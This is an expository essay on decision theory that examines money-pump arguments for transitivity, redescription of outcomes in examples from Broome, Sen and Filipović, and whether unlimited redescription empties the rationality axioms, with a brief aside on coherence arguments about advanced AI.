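# Fine individuation of outcomes and the charge that it makes the rationality axioms trivial

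## Preferences, transitivity and the money pump

In decision theory, the study of how a person should choose given what she wants and believes, transitivity is the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. People sometimes seem to violate this plausible requirement for ordinary reasons. Suppose an academic has three job offers, at 1955 salaries: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one because the extra standing matters more to her than $500, and she prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one for the same reason. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because the pay difference is then $1,000, which matters more to her than the standing, so her preferences form a cycle.

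Decision theorists often defend transitivity against such cases by individuating outcomes finely. They describe the objects of preference in more detail, so that what looked like one outcome in two comparisons turns out to be two, and the preferences no longer form a cycle. The usual complaint is that, unless something limits it, the same move works for any preferences, so transitivity forbids nothing. How much that complaint matters depends on what transitivity is for and why anyone thinks it irrational to violate it.

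### Outcomes, menus and choices

An *outcome* is what an agent ends up with, under a stated description, and her preferences rank outcomes. An *option* is something she can pick, and a *menu* is the set of options open to her in one choice. Each job offer is an option that leads for certain to one outcome, so one letter can stand for both. Let A be the full professorship, B the associate professorship and C the assistant professorship.

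An agent *weakly prefers* X to Y, written X ≽ Y, if she ranks X at least as high as Y. She *strictly prefers* X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y and not Y ≽ X. She is *indifferent* between them, written X ∼ Y, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. If neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X, she has no ranking of the two, and her preferences are incomplete. "Preference" on its own usually means strict preference.

*Transitivity*, then, is the condition that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. A *cycle* is a set of preferences that leads back to its start: A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A. Every such cycle violates transitivity, because the first two preferences call for A ≻ C, and strict preference cannot run both ways. It violates transitivity of weak preference too. (The converse fails. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C has broken transitivity without going in a circle.)

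Ordinary preferences can form cycles. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers the smaller amount whenever she can't taste a difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The job offers produce a cycle in much the same way, because a consideration that is outweighed in each small comparison adds up until it is enough to decide the large one.

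This has a counterpart in behaviour. A *choice function* specifies what the agent picks from each menu. It satisfies the *contraction property*, or property α, if whatever she picks from a larger menu, she also picks from any smaller menu that still contains it. If she would take the full professorship out of all three jobs, she should still take it when the associate professorship drops off the list. Suppose the academic follows her preferences when choosing between two jobs, so she picks A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. Then any single pick from {A, B, C} violates the contraction property. If she picks A, she should also pick A from {A, C}, but there she picks C. Picking B conflicts with her picking A from {A, B}, and picking C conflicts with her picking B from {B, C}.

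*Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) traces the contraction property, α, to Chernoff. It also states the general result that, under fairly weak assumptions about which menus there are, a transitive preference can account for an agent's choices exactly when they satisfy both α and a second condition, β. Roughly, β requires that if she is willing to pick either of two options from a small menu, then she is willing to pick both or neither when the menu is enlarged. If she always picks exactly one option, β is satisfied automatically, so her choices need only satisfy α.

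### Why theorists want the axiom

Economists and decision theorists often represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number u(X) to each outcome X so that X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). Cyclic preferences have no such function. The academic's preferences would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

Conversely, if an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes are transitive and complete, a utility function can represent them. Let each outcome's score be the number of outcomes, itself included, to which the agent weakly prefers it. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity the agent weakly prefers X to every outcome counted in Y's score, so X scores at least as high. If X ≻ Y, then X's score also counts X itself, which Y's score does not, so X scores strictly higher. The scores are therefore a utility function. Expected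 utility theory, on which an agent should weigh the utility of each outcome by its probability, requires transitivity and further axioms.

Donald Davidson took the point further by comparing preference with length, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number could mean as a measure of length, so we have to interpret "longer than" as transitive. He thought the same of "preferred to". The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't settle much, because numbers might simply not fit a person's preferences. That would be awkward for the theorist, but it would not obviously be a fault in the person.

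### Moderate and extreme Humeans

Whether it is a fault depends on what rationality can demand of preferences. David Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes two views that start from this claim. An *extreme Humean* holds that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A *moderate Humean* agrees that no single preference is irrational on its own but holds that some combinations are.

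Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, treats mainstream decision theory as a formal version of moderate Humeanism. Its axioms require preferences to be consistent and require nothing else of them, so the charge of triviality would be a serious one. Someone who thinks that rationality also condemns particular preferences, such as preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, could give up transitivity and still criticize those preferences as irrational. A moderate Humean has only the consistency conditions, of which transitivity is the simplest.

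It also limits the arguments a moderate Humean can use against the academic. The Humean can't say that $1,000 is too little to outweigh a professor's standing, or that $500 is enough. She has to show that something is wrong with the three preferences *together*, by the academic's own standards, which is what the money pump is supposed to do.

### The dean's three contracts

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her paying for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson tells the standard story with a corrupt dean who has heard about an academic's preferences. She holds contract A, the full professorship at $5,000, but prefers contract C, the assistant professorship at $6,000, so she bribes the dean with $20 to switch. She prefers contract B, the associate professorship, to C, so she gives him another $20 for B. She also prefers A to B, so she gives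 him a third $20 to get A back. She now has her original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her C again.

The example comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), where Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring it. In their version, a "cynical department head" takes bribes of $25 each from a Mr. S. The story breaks off after two payments, just as the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant professorship after all.

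The main argument Davidson and his co-authors give against Mr. S., which doesn't involve money, is that he can't choose rationally from the three jobs. They say a rational choice selects an alternative to which the agent prefers no other, and for each job there is another he likes better. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show that Mr. S. could be exploited, and thinks they may have meant only that he would regret whatever he picked. That argument is weaker than it looks, since a cyclic agent could adopt a less strict rule for choosing from three options. Gustafsson discusses one that allows her to take any of A, B and C but not A minus some money. The money pump still works against an agent who follows this rule if she plans without considering whether she will keep to her plan.

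The money pump assumes that the agent cares about money and that, for each swap she favours, she would pay some sum, however small, to make it. Without the second assumption, she could block the pump by never paying for a swap. The assumption seems fair, though, because if she prefers one contract to another, she should prefer it by some margin.

### Looking ahead

A more serious problem is that the academic takes each trade as if it were the last, without knowing what the dean has planned. If she loses because he knows more than she does, her losses aren't evidence that she is irrational. So the argument has to suppose that she knows the whole series of offers in advance, but then she can plan for it.

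Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, work this through with a single payment, which is enough for exploitation. Let A⁻ be the full professorship minus $20. The academic still prefers A⁻ to B, and she prefers C to both A and A⁻. She is offered swaps of A for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻, and the series ends as soon as she refuses one. She reasons by *backward induction*, working out what she would do at the last choice, treating that as settled, and moving back a step.

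At the third offer, she would swap B for A⁻. So accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A⁻, while refusing means keeping C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C, while refusing means keeping A. She accepts and makes no further trades, so she ends up with a job she prefers to her original one and still has all her money.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gets round this escape with an exploiter who repeats any offer she refuses, making up to three offers in all. Working backwards, she sees that refusing the first offer would leave her with B in the end and accepting it would leave her with A⁻. She prefers A⁻, so she accepts and pays. The weakness is that part of her forecast assumes she would act rationally after a refusal that, by the same reasoning, would be irrational. It is unclear why she should trust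 herself to act rationally once she had acted irrationally.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by turning the order of the offers round. The academic holds A. First the dean invites her to hand over $20, keep her contract and hear no more about it (A for A⁻). If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C in exchange for A. Any acceptance ends the business. From the last choice to the first, her reasoning goes like this:

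| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she ends up with | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A for C | C | A | C |
| Second: A for B | B | C | B |
| First: A for A⁻ | A⁻ | B | A⁻ |

She hands the dean $20 for nothing. By refusing three times she could have kept the full professorship for free, and she knew it.

This argument requires her to trust her own future rationality much less than the persistent exploiter argument does, because it never assumes that she would stay rational after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. Then she would still be rational at the second. Suppose that refusing the second were rational too. Then she would still be rational at the third, where she would take C. Foreseeing this, she should have taken B at the second, so refusing the second was not rational after all. She would therefore take B at the second offer. But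 then refusing the first gets her B when she could have had A⁻, which she prefers, so refusing the first was not rational either. The dean could also take more than $20. If a cent's difference never reverses any of her three preferences, a longer series of the same kind will take more than a million dollars from her.

One can object that paying the dean is sensible, given that she can't trust herself to turn down C later. Gustafsson agrees. He criticises the structure of her preferences, not her choice at the first offer, because those preferences put A out of her reach. Without the cycle, she could simply keep the contract. Another objection is that she could resolve at the start to refuse everything and then stick to it. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that at the third offer she would have to choose A while preferring C, all things considered, and that choosing against one's own preference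 like this is itself irrational. That reply is plausible but open to dispute, because it assumes that only what lies ahead of a choice bears on whether the choice is rational. It hardly matters that few people ever meet such a dean, since on Gustafsson's view whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on her luck in the situations she faces.

So the money pump is a reasonably strong argument against the academic, and a moderate Humean can accept it because it leaves open which of the three preferences she should give up. But it assumes that her preferences really are cyclic. That leaves two replies for someone whose preferences look as reasonable as hers, or as those of Maurice, the reluctant traveller in Broome's example.

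She can admit the cycle and deny that rationality requires transitivity, or at least that it does so in every case. Filipović comes close to this view, treating transitivity as a norm for only some kinds of decision. Anyone who holds it needs to answer the money pump argument, and probably also to explain what to choose when all the options in the cycle are available at once.

Or she can keep transitivity and deny that her preferences form a cycle. This reply is as old as the money pump. Davidson and colleagues consider someone who prefers x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x at a later time. They answer that x at the first time and x at the second are different alternatives, x₁ and x₂, so the preferences run x₁ ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x₂ and there is no cycle. They add that the same approach will resolve many other apparent counterexamples. But they don't apply it to Mr. S., whose reasons, they say,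 could never be good enough to justify the whole set of preferences. They offer no rule for deciding when to describe the alternatives more finely and when to call the person irrational.

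## How a finer description removes a cycle

Davidson and his co-authors split an alternative in two according to when someone faced it. Most later writers use an example from John Broome, in which the split depends on what the person turned down. Filipović sets out the reasons in that example.

Maurice can stay at home (H), visit Rome (R) or go mountaineering (M). He prefers home to Rome because visiting cities bores him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he doesn't like to be a coward and thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. (He thinks of choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured, not cowardly.) His preferences therefore form a cycle, H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, although each one seems reasonable.

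The defence is that "staying at home" covers two outcomes. Let H_R be staying home having turned down Rome, and H_M staying home having turned down mountaineering. Only H_M is cowardly. When Maurice prefers home to Rome he has H_R in mind, and when he prefers mountaineering to home he has H_M in mind. His preferences are then

H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M

and the cycle has gone. To be fully transitive he must also prefer H_R to M, H_R to H_M, and R to H_M, but nothing in his story stands in the way of that.

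### The general procedure

*Redescription* means replacing a coarse list of outcomes with a finer one. It can remove a cycle when an outcome that appears at two places in the cycle has a feature in one comparison that it lacks in the other. Adding that feature to the description splits the outcome in two, so the preferences form a chain instead of a cycle.

Every outcome in a cycle is the better of one pair and the worse of another, so splitting any of them would remove the cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, illustrates this, perhaps by accident. In his prose Maurice distinguishes two mountaineering outcomes, while his notation splits staying at home (H). If M_H is mountaineering having turned down home, and M_R is mountaineering having turned down Rome (R), the result is M_H ≻ H ≻ R ≻ M_R, which has no cycle either.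 Maurice's own explanation favours splitting H, since the cowardice belongs to staying at home.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, state the procedure formally. For each option x, they consider every pair (x, A), meaning that the agent picks x from menu A. They group the pairs that are alike in every feature relevant to her criterion for choosing. They treat each group as a new option and rewrite her menus and choices in terms of these new options.

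Three of Maurice's pairs involve staying at home: (H, {H, R}), (H, {H, M}) and (H, {H, R, M}). Mountaineering is available in the last two, so staying at home is presumably cowardly in both, and they form one group, H_M. The remaining pair is H_R.

The finer description also helps with the menu of all three options, which was awkward for the academic with the job offers. Staying at home is now H_M, so Maurice's menu is {H_M, R, M}, and he picks Rome. On the coarse description, this violates the contraction property, because he picks Rome from all three options but not from {H, R}. On the finer description there is no violation, because the larger menu no longer contains {H_R, R}, and he also picks Rome from {R, M}, which it does contain.

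Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that redescription of this kind never creates a violation of the contraction property. But it can remove violations, and sometimes a single ranking then accounts for all the agent's choices.

They also group pairs by the features of the choice, not by how good or bad the choice is. Suppose that at a party, taking the only pear is just as rude as taking one of many pears after the hostess has said she grew the apples herself. These are still different outcomes, because they are rude for different reasons.

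### Cake, tea and apples

Several of the standard examples come from the economist Amartya Sen. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss two of them in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* In one, a guest has first choice of pieces of cake, labelled x, y and z from smallest to largest. She takes y from {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}, because she thinks it polite to take the second-largest piece.

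This violates the contraction property, but there is no cycle. If she keeps to her rule, she takes the smaller of any two pieces, so her choices between pairs rank x above y, y above z, and x above z. That ranking is transitive, but if she followed it she would take x from the menu of three, and she takes y. So no ranking of the three pieces accounts for all her choices. Baccelli and Mongin consider this failure more basic than a failure of transitivity, because a preference has to exist before it can be transitive.

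One way to redescribe her options is to include what is left for the other person, so that "x for her and y for the other" is a different outcome from "x for her and y or z for the other". Neither menu then contains the other, so the contraction property is *vacuously satisfied*, meaning it holds only because its "if" clause is never met.

The other way is to name the pieces by rank. The guest chooses from {next-to-largest, largest} and from {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}, and takes the next-to-largest both times. If we take these descriptions literally, the second menu contains the first and she makes the same pick from both, so the property applies and she satisfies it. Baccelli and Mongin say that the property holds vacuously here too, but that doesn't seem right. However, describing the pieces by rank not only splits outcomes but also counts x from the menu of two and y from the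 menu of three as the same outcome, although they are different pieces of cake.

In Sen's other example, an acquaintance invites a woman to his home for tea. She would rather go than not, but when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she decides not to go. She picks "not going" from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which again violates the contraction property without forming a cycle. She has learned something about her host from the larger menu. If we treat tea with nothing else on offer and tea with cocaine also on offer as different outcomes, she prefers the first to not going, and not going to the second.

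Mamou attributes to Sen a version with fruit that does violate transitivity. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politeness makes her take the small apple over the big one. Here the norm affects only one of the three comparisons, because she apparently sees nothing greedy in taking a big apple and leaving an orange. The big apple is the outcome to split:

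big apple, leaving an orange ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple, leaving a small apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He didn't offer his examples as a defence of the axioms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that redescription doesn't refute his argument, and they seem to be right. Someone who saw only Maurice's three choices, without knowing about his fear of being a coward, would have no reason to split home rather than Rome into two outcomes.

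### What goes into the description

Theorists split outcomes using different kinds of features. Maurice's two evenings at home differ in what he turned down. In the cake and apple examples, the outcomes differ in whether taking the item breaks a norm of conduct. These two kinds of features overlap, because Maurice also has a standard of courage that he doesn't want to fall short of, and identifying the second-largest piece of cake requires looking at the others.

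In the tea example, the menu gives the chooser information. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had an earlier example of this kind, in which a restaurant customer offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then tells him that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and he switches to steak. He thinks that only good restaurants serve those dishes, and that only a good restaurant can be trusted with a steak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate this from the politeness cases, because one can describe a steak's quality without mentioning the menu. The waiter's correction changes the customer's beliefs but not his tastes, so a finer description could treat ordering steak as a gamble with, say, a 40% chance of a good steak before the correction and a 90% chance after it.

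Feelings can also distinguish outcomes. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that, if he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly watching it after refusing a trip to the mountains, but not after refusing only Rome. An evening at home is therefore two different outcomes, depending on whether he feels silly.

Outcomes may also differ in their history. The philosopher James Dreier contrasts $100 that someone stole with $100 that she received as a gift. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, makes the related point that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. A guest might care whether she took the largest piece of cake herself or her host put it on her plate.

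Some of these are easier to accept as differences between *outcomes* than others. Maurice feels silly during one evening at home but not the other, so the two evenings would differ even if we ignored how he came to be there. The stolen $100 buys exactly what the gift buys, so to count them as two outcomes, we have to treat how a person got the money as part of the outcome. That isn't unreasonable, and plenty of people would care about it, but it is a wider idea of an outcome than the money alone.

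### Savage's consequences

The best argument for describing outcomes this finely is that decision theory already required it. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory, one of the two standard versions, the things an agent may end up with are called "consequences", and the consequence of an act depends on the state of the world. Mamou quotes Savage's requirement that the states "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed", and takes it to mean that the description must include every feature of the consequences that the agent cares about. If someone deciding whether to go to an Italian restaurant cares whether it serves tiramisu, the description of her problem has to include that. Filipović reads Savage similarly, and thinks that most of the theorists who introduced such axioms may have had this in mind.

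If so, H, R and M were the wrong list of outcomes for Maurice, because he cares about not being a coward and the list leaves that out. The cycle is a sign that someone described his problem badly, and we can't yet conclude from it whether he is rational.

This is easy to accept in more ordinary cases. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention a consumer who chooses cold salad over hot soup in very warm weather, and soup over salad in cold weather. We would say that the descriptions "soup" and "salad" left out the weather, which mattered to her, not that she contradicted herself. It seems fair to treat Maurice the same way.

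But the argument works only if Maurice really cares about cowardice. If he thought of it afterwards to make his preferences look better, then the coarse list left out nothing relevant and his preferences were cyclic all along.

Redescription also has a drawback even when the agent is sincere. Filipović points out that it turns a consideration that mattered in only one comparison into a permanent property of the outcome, which then counts in every comparison. That rules out valuing an outcome only in relation to its alternative. Maurice may think of home as the same thing throughout but judge it by different standards when the alternative is a trip to the mountains. If so, the finer description misrepresents how he thinks, even though it gets his choices right.

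Savage's requirement is less help to the academic with the three job offers. Her full professorship has the same standing and the same $5,000 salary whichever job she compares it with. Her reasons concern only standing and salary, so they give no ground for splitting the professorship into two outcomes. The procedure itself would still allow her to count a full professorship taken over a salary of $5,500 as one outcome and a full professorship taken over a salary of $6,000 as another.

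## Why unlimited redescription makes transitivity empty

If the academic may count the full professorship as two outcomes without a reason, anyone with cyclic preferences may split outcomes in the same way. A short proof shows that, with no limit on redescription, a transitive ranking can account for every possible pattern of choice.

### Putting the menu into the outcome

Take any choice function that picks one option from each menu, however erratically. Relabel every option x in menu S as the pair (x, S), meaning "x, when the menu is S". Then give (x, S) a utility of 1 if the agent picks x from S, and 0 otherwise.

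Each relabelled menu now contains exactly one outcome with a utility of 1, and it is the one she picks. So she chooses just as she would if she always took the outcome with the highest utility. A ranking by utility is transitive because the numbers are. The proof assumes nothing about her choices, so it covers all of them. (If she picks differently from the same menu on different days, we can add the date to the label, much as Davidson and his co-authors did with x₁ and x₂.)

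We can also see this without utilities, from the preferences that her choices display. Those preferences could violate transitivity only if they formed a chain, in which some outcome is worse than one thing and better than another. But each pair (x, S) occurs in only one menu. Her choices show her preferring it to something only if she picks it there, and preferring something to it only if she doesn't, so no chain can form.

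The academic's choices between pairs of her full (A), associate (B) and assistant (C) professorships show how this works. Let A_B be the full professorship when the associate one is the alternative, and so on for the others. Her three jobs become six outcomes:

| Menu | She picks | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | A_B | B_A |
| {B, C} | B | B_C | C_B |
| {A, C} | C | C_A | A_C |

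Her preferences are A_B ≻ B_A, B_C ≻ C_B and C_A ≻ A_C. No two of these preferences share an outcome, so transitivity does not apply to them.

On the coarse description, transitivity rules out many patterns of choice. Suppose someone picks one job from each pair of A, B and C, and one from the menu of all three. She can do this in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways, and only six of them fit a strict ranking of the jobs. Once the menu is part of the outcome, all 24 fit a strict ranking of the outcomes. Her choices from some menus are then no evidence of what she will choose from others. If she picks A over B and B over C, we can't infer that she will pick A over C, because A and C, when offered as a pair, are new outcomes that we have never seen her choose between.

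Banning every feature that depends on the menu from the description of an outcome would also take away Maurice's defence, since H_R and H_M differ in what he turned down. We could describe H_M as "staying home and being a coward" without mentioning the menu, but whether he is a coward still depends on what was on it. A useful limit would have to allow some facts about the menu and exclude others.

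Decision theorists saw the danger early, mostly while discussing other axioms. Baccelli and Mongin collect three of their warnings. In 1968 Raiffa considered, without endorsing it, the idea that winning nothing with regret is a different outcome from winning nothing without regret. He complained that with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky said more generally in 1975 that, without constraints, one can always interpret the consequences so that they satisfy the axioms, but the theory is then empty, both as a description of what people do and as a standard for what they should do. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) said that one of Savage's axioms would become a tautology if theorists redefined the consequences whenever someone seemed to violate it. They concluded that theorists must balance redefining consequences against letting violations stand. That seems right,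 but it doesn't tell us which violations to let stand.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah reached the same result in a 2018 forum post by treating whole histories as outcomes. He was arguing against the claim that "coherence arguments", such as money pumps, show that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. As AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, however an agent behaves, it could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could assign 1 to whatever it actually does. Grace also makes the main reply to Shah, which is that coherence arguments may still count against behaviour that they permit. If she is right, the arguments could be some evidence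 about how AI systems will behave, but they wouldn't show that the twitching creature is irrational.

### What a smaller split still requires

Few people would describe outcomes as finely as the proof does. Filipović gives a smaller split that is enough to remove any cycle of three. Divide A into A_B and A_C, and leave B and C as they were. The preferences become

A_B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A_C

and there is no cycle. This time they do form a chain, so transitivity has something to apply to. It requires the agent to prefer A_B to C, B to A_C, and A_B to A_C.

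If we take the labels literally, so that A_B is available only from {A, B} and A_C only from {A, C}, she could never display any of these preferences in a choice. She can't choose between A_B and C, because with C on the menu, A would no longer be A_B. She can't choose between B and A_C, because A_C is available only when C is the sole alternative. Nor can she choose between A_B and A_C, because the same job would have to be on offer twice, once with B as the only alternative and once with C.

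A preference between two outcomes is *practical* if both could be available in one choice, and *non-practical* if they could not. The academic's original three preferences are practical, and the three that transitivity adds are non-practical.

The preference for A_B over A_C matters most, because without it the academic violates transitivity even on the finer description. Suppose she says that a full professorship at $5,000 is the same to her whatever she turned down, so she is indifferent between A_B and A_C. Then her preferences form a cycle, A_B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A_C ∼ A_B. Splitting all three jobs loosens this constraint but doesn't remove it. With six outcomes she could be indifferent between A_B and A_C, but if she were also indifferent between B_A and B_C and between C_A and C_B, the cycle would return.

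So even on the finest description, transitivity limits her preferences, but it no longer limits her choices, because whatever she picks, some set of non-practical preferences would make the whole pattern transitive. James Dreier thinks the remaining limit on preferences is enough to save the axiom.

How much it is worth depends partly on what a preference is. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition common in economics books, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A over B, given a choice between them. He adopts it only to make progress, and says it needs fixing to allow for indifference. It also seems to leave no room for non-practical preferences, since no possible choice would reveal them. To make sense of them, we need some other idea of preference, such as a judgement about which of two outcomes would be better. This isn't far-fetched, since Maurice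 can tell us that he would rather spend an evening at home without feeling like a coward than spend one feeling like a coward, although nobody could ever offer him the choice between H_R and H_M. But an observer who knew only the academic's choices could never show that she lacks the non-practical preferences she needs.

### Empty axioms and vacuous satisfaction

An axiom is *empty* if every possible pattern of choice is compatible with it. An axiom can be empty without being vacuously satisfied, and vice versa, but the two are easy to confuse because transitivity is both in the proof above.

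Someone who has only ever compared two jobs satisfies transitivity vacuously. But the axiom isn't empty, because it would rule out a cycle if she went on to compare a third. Conversely, suppose we allow any split but use only the small one, of A into A_B and A_C. The academic's preferences then meet the "if" clause of transitivity, so she doesn't satisfy the axiom vacuously. The axiom is still empty, because whatever she chooses, some split is available that avoids a violation.

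One split alone therefore doesn't make transitivity empty. On Maurice's redescription, his menu is {H_M, R, M} when all three options are open. He prefers R to M and M to H_M, so transitivity requires him to prefer R to H_M, and this preference is practical. If he follows his preferences, he has to pick Rome. If he stayed at home instead, he would go against his own finer ranking and need another split to excuse the choice. Transitivity becomes empty only if he is always allowed a further split.

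Baccelli and Mongin's objection to vacuous satisfaction is separate from the worry that redescription is too easy. They think a good redescription should make the axiom *require* the puzzling choice, given the agent's other preferences, because an axiom that merely permits a choice doesn't explain it. This may be too much to ask of every redescription, but it is a helpful test. Maurice's redescription passes it in part. Nothing in his other preferences requires him to prefer mountaineering to staying home as a coward, so transitivity doesn't explain that preference. But transitivity does require him to pick Rome from the menu of three, the choice that violated the contraction property on the coarse description. The six-outcome version of the academic's preferences fails the test completely.

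### Herb's shares

The academic is easy to understand, even if one thinks she is irrational. By contrast, Filipović describes an investor, Herb, whose preferences are just arbitrary. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only objective is a higher return. He hates the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of investing in Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he thinks Fiat is a good investment when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

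Splitting Fiat into two outcomes rescues him:

Fiat rather than Renault ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat rather than Volkswagen

This has the same form as H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M, so transitivity does not distinguish Herb from Maurice. Maurice must be reasonable and Herb ridiculous because of their reasons for the split, and transitivity constrains only their preferences.

Filipović thinks whether we find Herb irrational matters less than what follows if we can't call him irrational. If Herb counts as rational, so does anyone else with cyclic preferences, since the letters A, B and C could stand for anything.

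We can't always criticise Herb's beliefs instead, because his preferences need not rest on a false one. In the passage that Mamou quotes, Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable when a false judgement accompanies it, though he adds that, strictly, only the judgement is unreasonable. If Herb believed that Fiat shares pay more when Renault is the alternative, a Humean could tell him that he was wrong. But Herb may know what each share will pay and still hate the idea of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen.

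We could instead disallow differences that consist only in what the alternative was. Filipović replies with a new example, in which Herb thinks that shares in Italian car companies will do worse than shares in German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Being Italian is a feature of Fiat and not of the menu, yet this reason is no better than the old one. The new example probably still depends on the menu, though, because Fiat is just as Italian when the alternative is Renault, so the two Fiat outcomes still differ only in what Herb turned down. The example does show that someone like Herb can always cite a feature of the shares themselves as his reason, so a limit on redescription has to depend on how good the reason is, or at least on whether he really has it.

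### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

Broome uses this result against the moderate Humean, who criticises only combinations of preferences. Mamou reconstructs his argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice is rational, although his preferences over H, R and M form a cycle.
3. Splitting H into H_R and H_M removes the conflict, because his preferences over the finer outcomes are transitive.
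4. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity places no limit on their practical preferences.
5. There are two ways to prevent this. We can refuse to count some outcomes as different, or we can count them as different but say that rationality requires indifference between them.
6. A moderate Humean can't accept either.
7. So she has to allow any practical preferences whatever, just as an extreme Humean does.

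Most of the controversy is about whether the moderate Humean has to reject both ways of setting a limit. Broome thinks she does. Suppose the Humean wants to say that Herb is irrational. His preferences are transitive if he prefers "Fiat rather than Renault" to "Fiat rather than Volkswagen", so she has to say that he may not have that preference. This would be a *rational requirement of indifference*, a demand of rationality that an agent have no preference between two given outcomes. But such a requirement rules out a single preference, whatever else Herb prefers. On Broome's view, a Humean can't let rationality "deny a person the right to prefer anything to anything else", so long as the preference is consistent with the person's other preferences.

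Saying that the two Fiat outcomes are really one doesn't obviously help. If her reason is that nobody could reasonably care about the difference, she is again telling Herb what he may care about.

She also cannot fall back on the other constraint that moderate Humeans accept, which concerns means and ends. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* Broome says that if you have no intrinsic preference between two actions, it is irrational to prefer the one whose result you like less. Herb does not violate this constraint, because he does have an intrinsic preference. He hates the very idea of investing in Fiat instead of Volkswagen, whatever the shares pay.

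Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". But the seven steps show only that she becomes extreme *in practice*. She can still call someone with cyclic practical preferences irrational if he lacks the non-practical preferences to go with them, which an extreme Humean can't do. Broome therefore also needs to claim that a limit on non-practical preferences is not enough to make the Humean's view moderate. That claim is very plausible if having a preference is just being disposed to choose, but less plausible if people can have preferences that no choice would reveal.

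One way to resist the argument is to deny, as Filipović would, that rational preferences must always be transitive. Then Maurice needs no redescription, and there is no reason to permit the splits that rescue Herb.

Denying that Maurice is rational would not affect the proof that redescription can rescue any cycle, because the proof doesn't depend on him. His example is there to make redescription look attractive. If he insists that he has four outcomes in mind rather than three, a Humean who calls him irrational still has to explain why he can't describe his options that way.

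Mamou denies that the moderate Humean must reject every limit. He argues that decision theory takes Savage's requirement for granted and doesn't determine whether a description is legitimate. This suggests a way for the Humean to refuse to split an outcome without criticising anyone's preferences. The academic cares only about standing and salary, so A_B and A_C are the same outcome *for her*, and her preferences are cyclic. The Humean is claiming that she is indifferent between them, not that she ought to be. I think this is the Humean's most promising reply, but it applies more easily to the academic than to Herb, who does mind which shares he turned down.

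Broome accepts the argument and gives up Humeanism. He allows people to distinguish outcomes only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

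## Broome's limit: differences that justify a preference

Under Broome's principle, which Filipović quotes, we should count two outcomes as different if and only if something about them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome calls such a difference a *justifier*. So Maurice may treat H_R and H_M, his two evenings at home, as two outcomes only if they differ in a justifier. If they don't, there is only one outcome, H, and his preferences are cyclic after all.

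Broome also offers an alternative that lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but limits what they may prefer. If two outcomes don't differ in a way that justifies a preference, rationality requires people to be indifferent between them.

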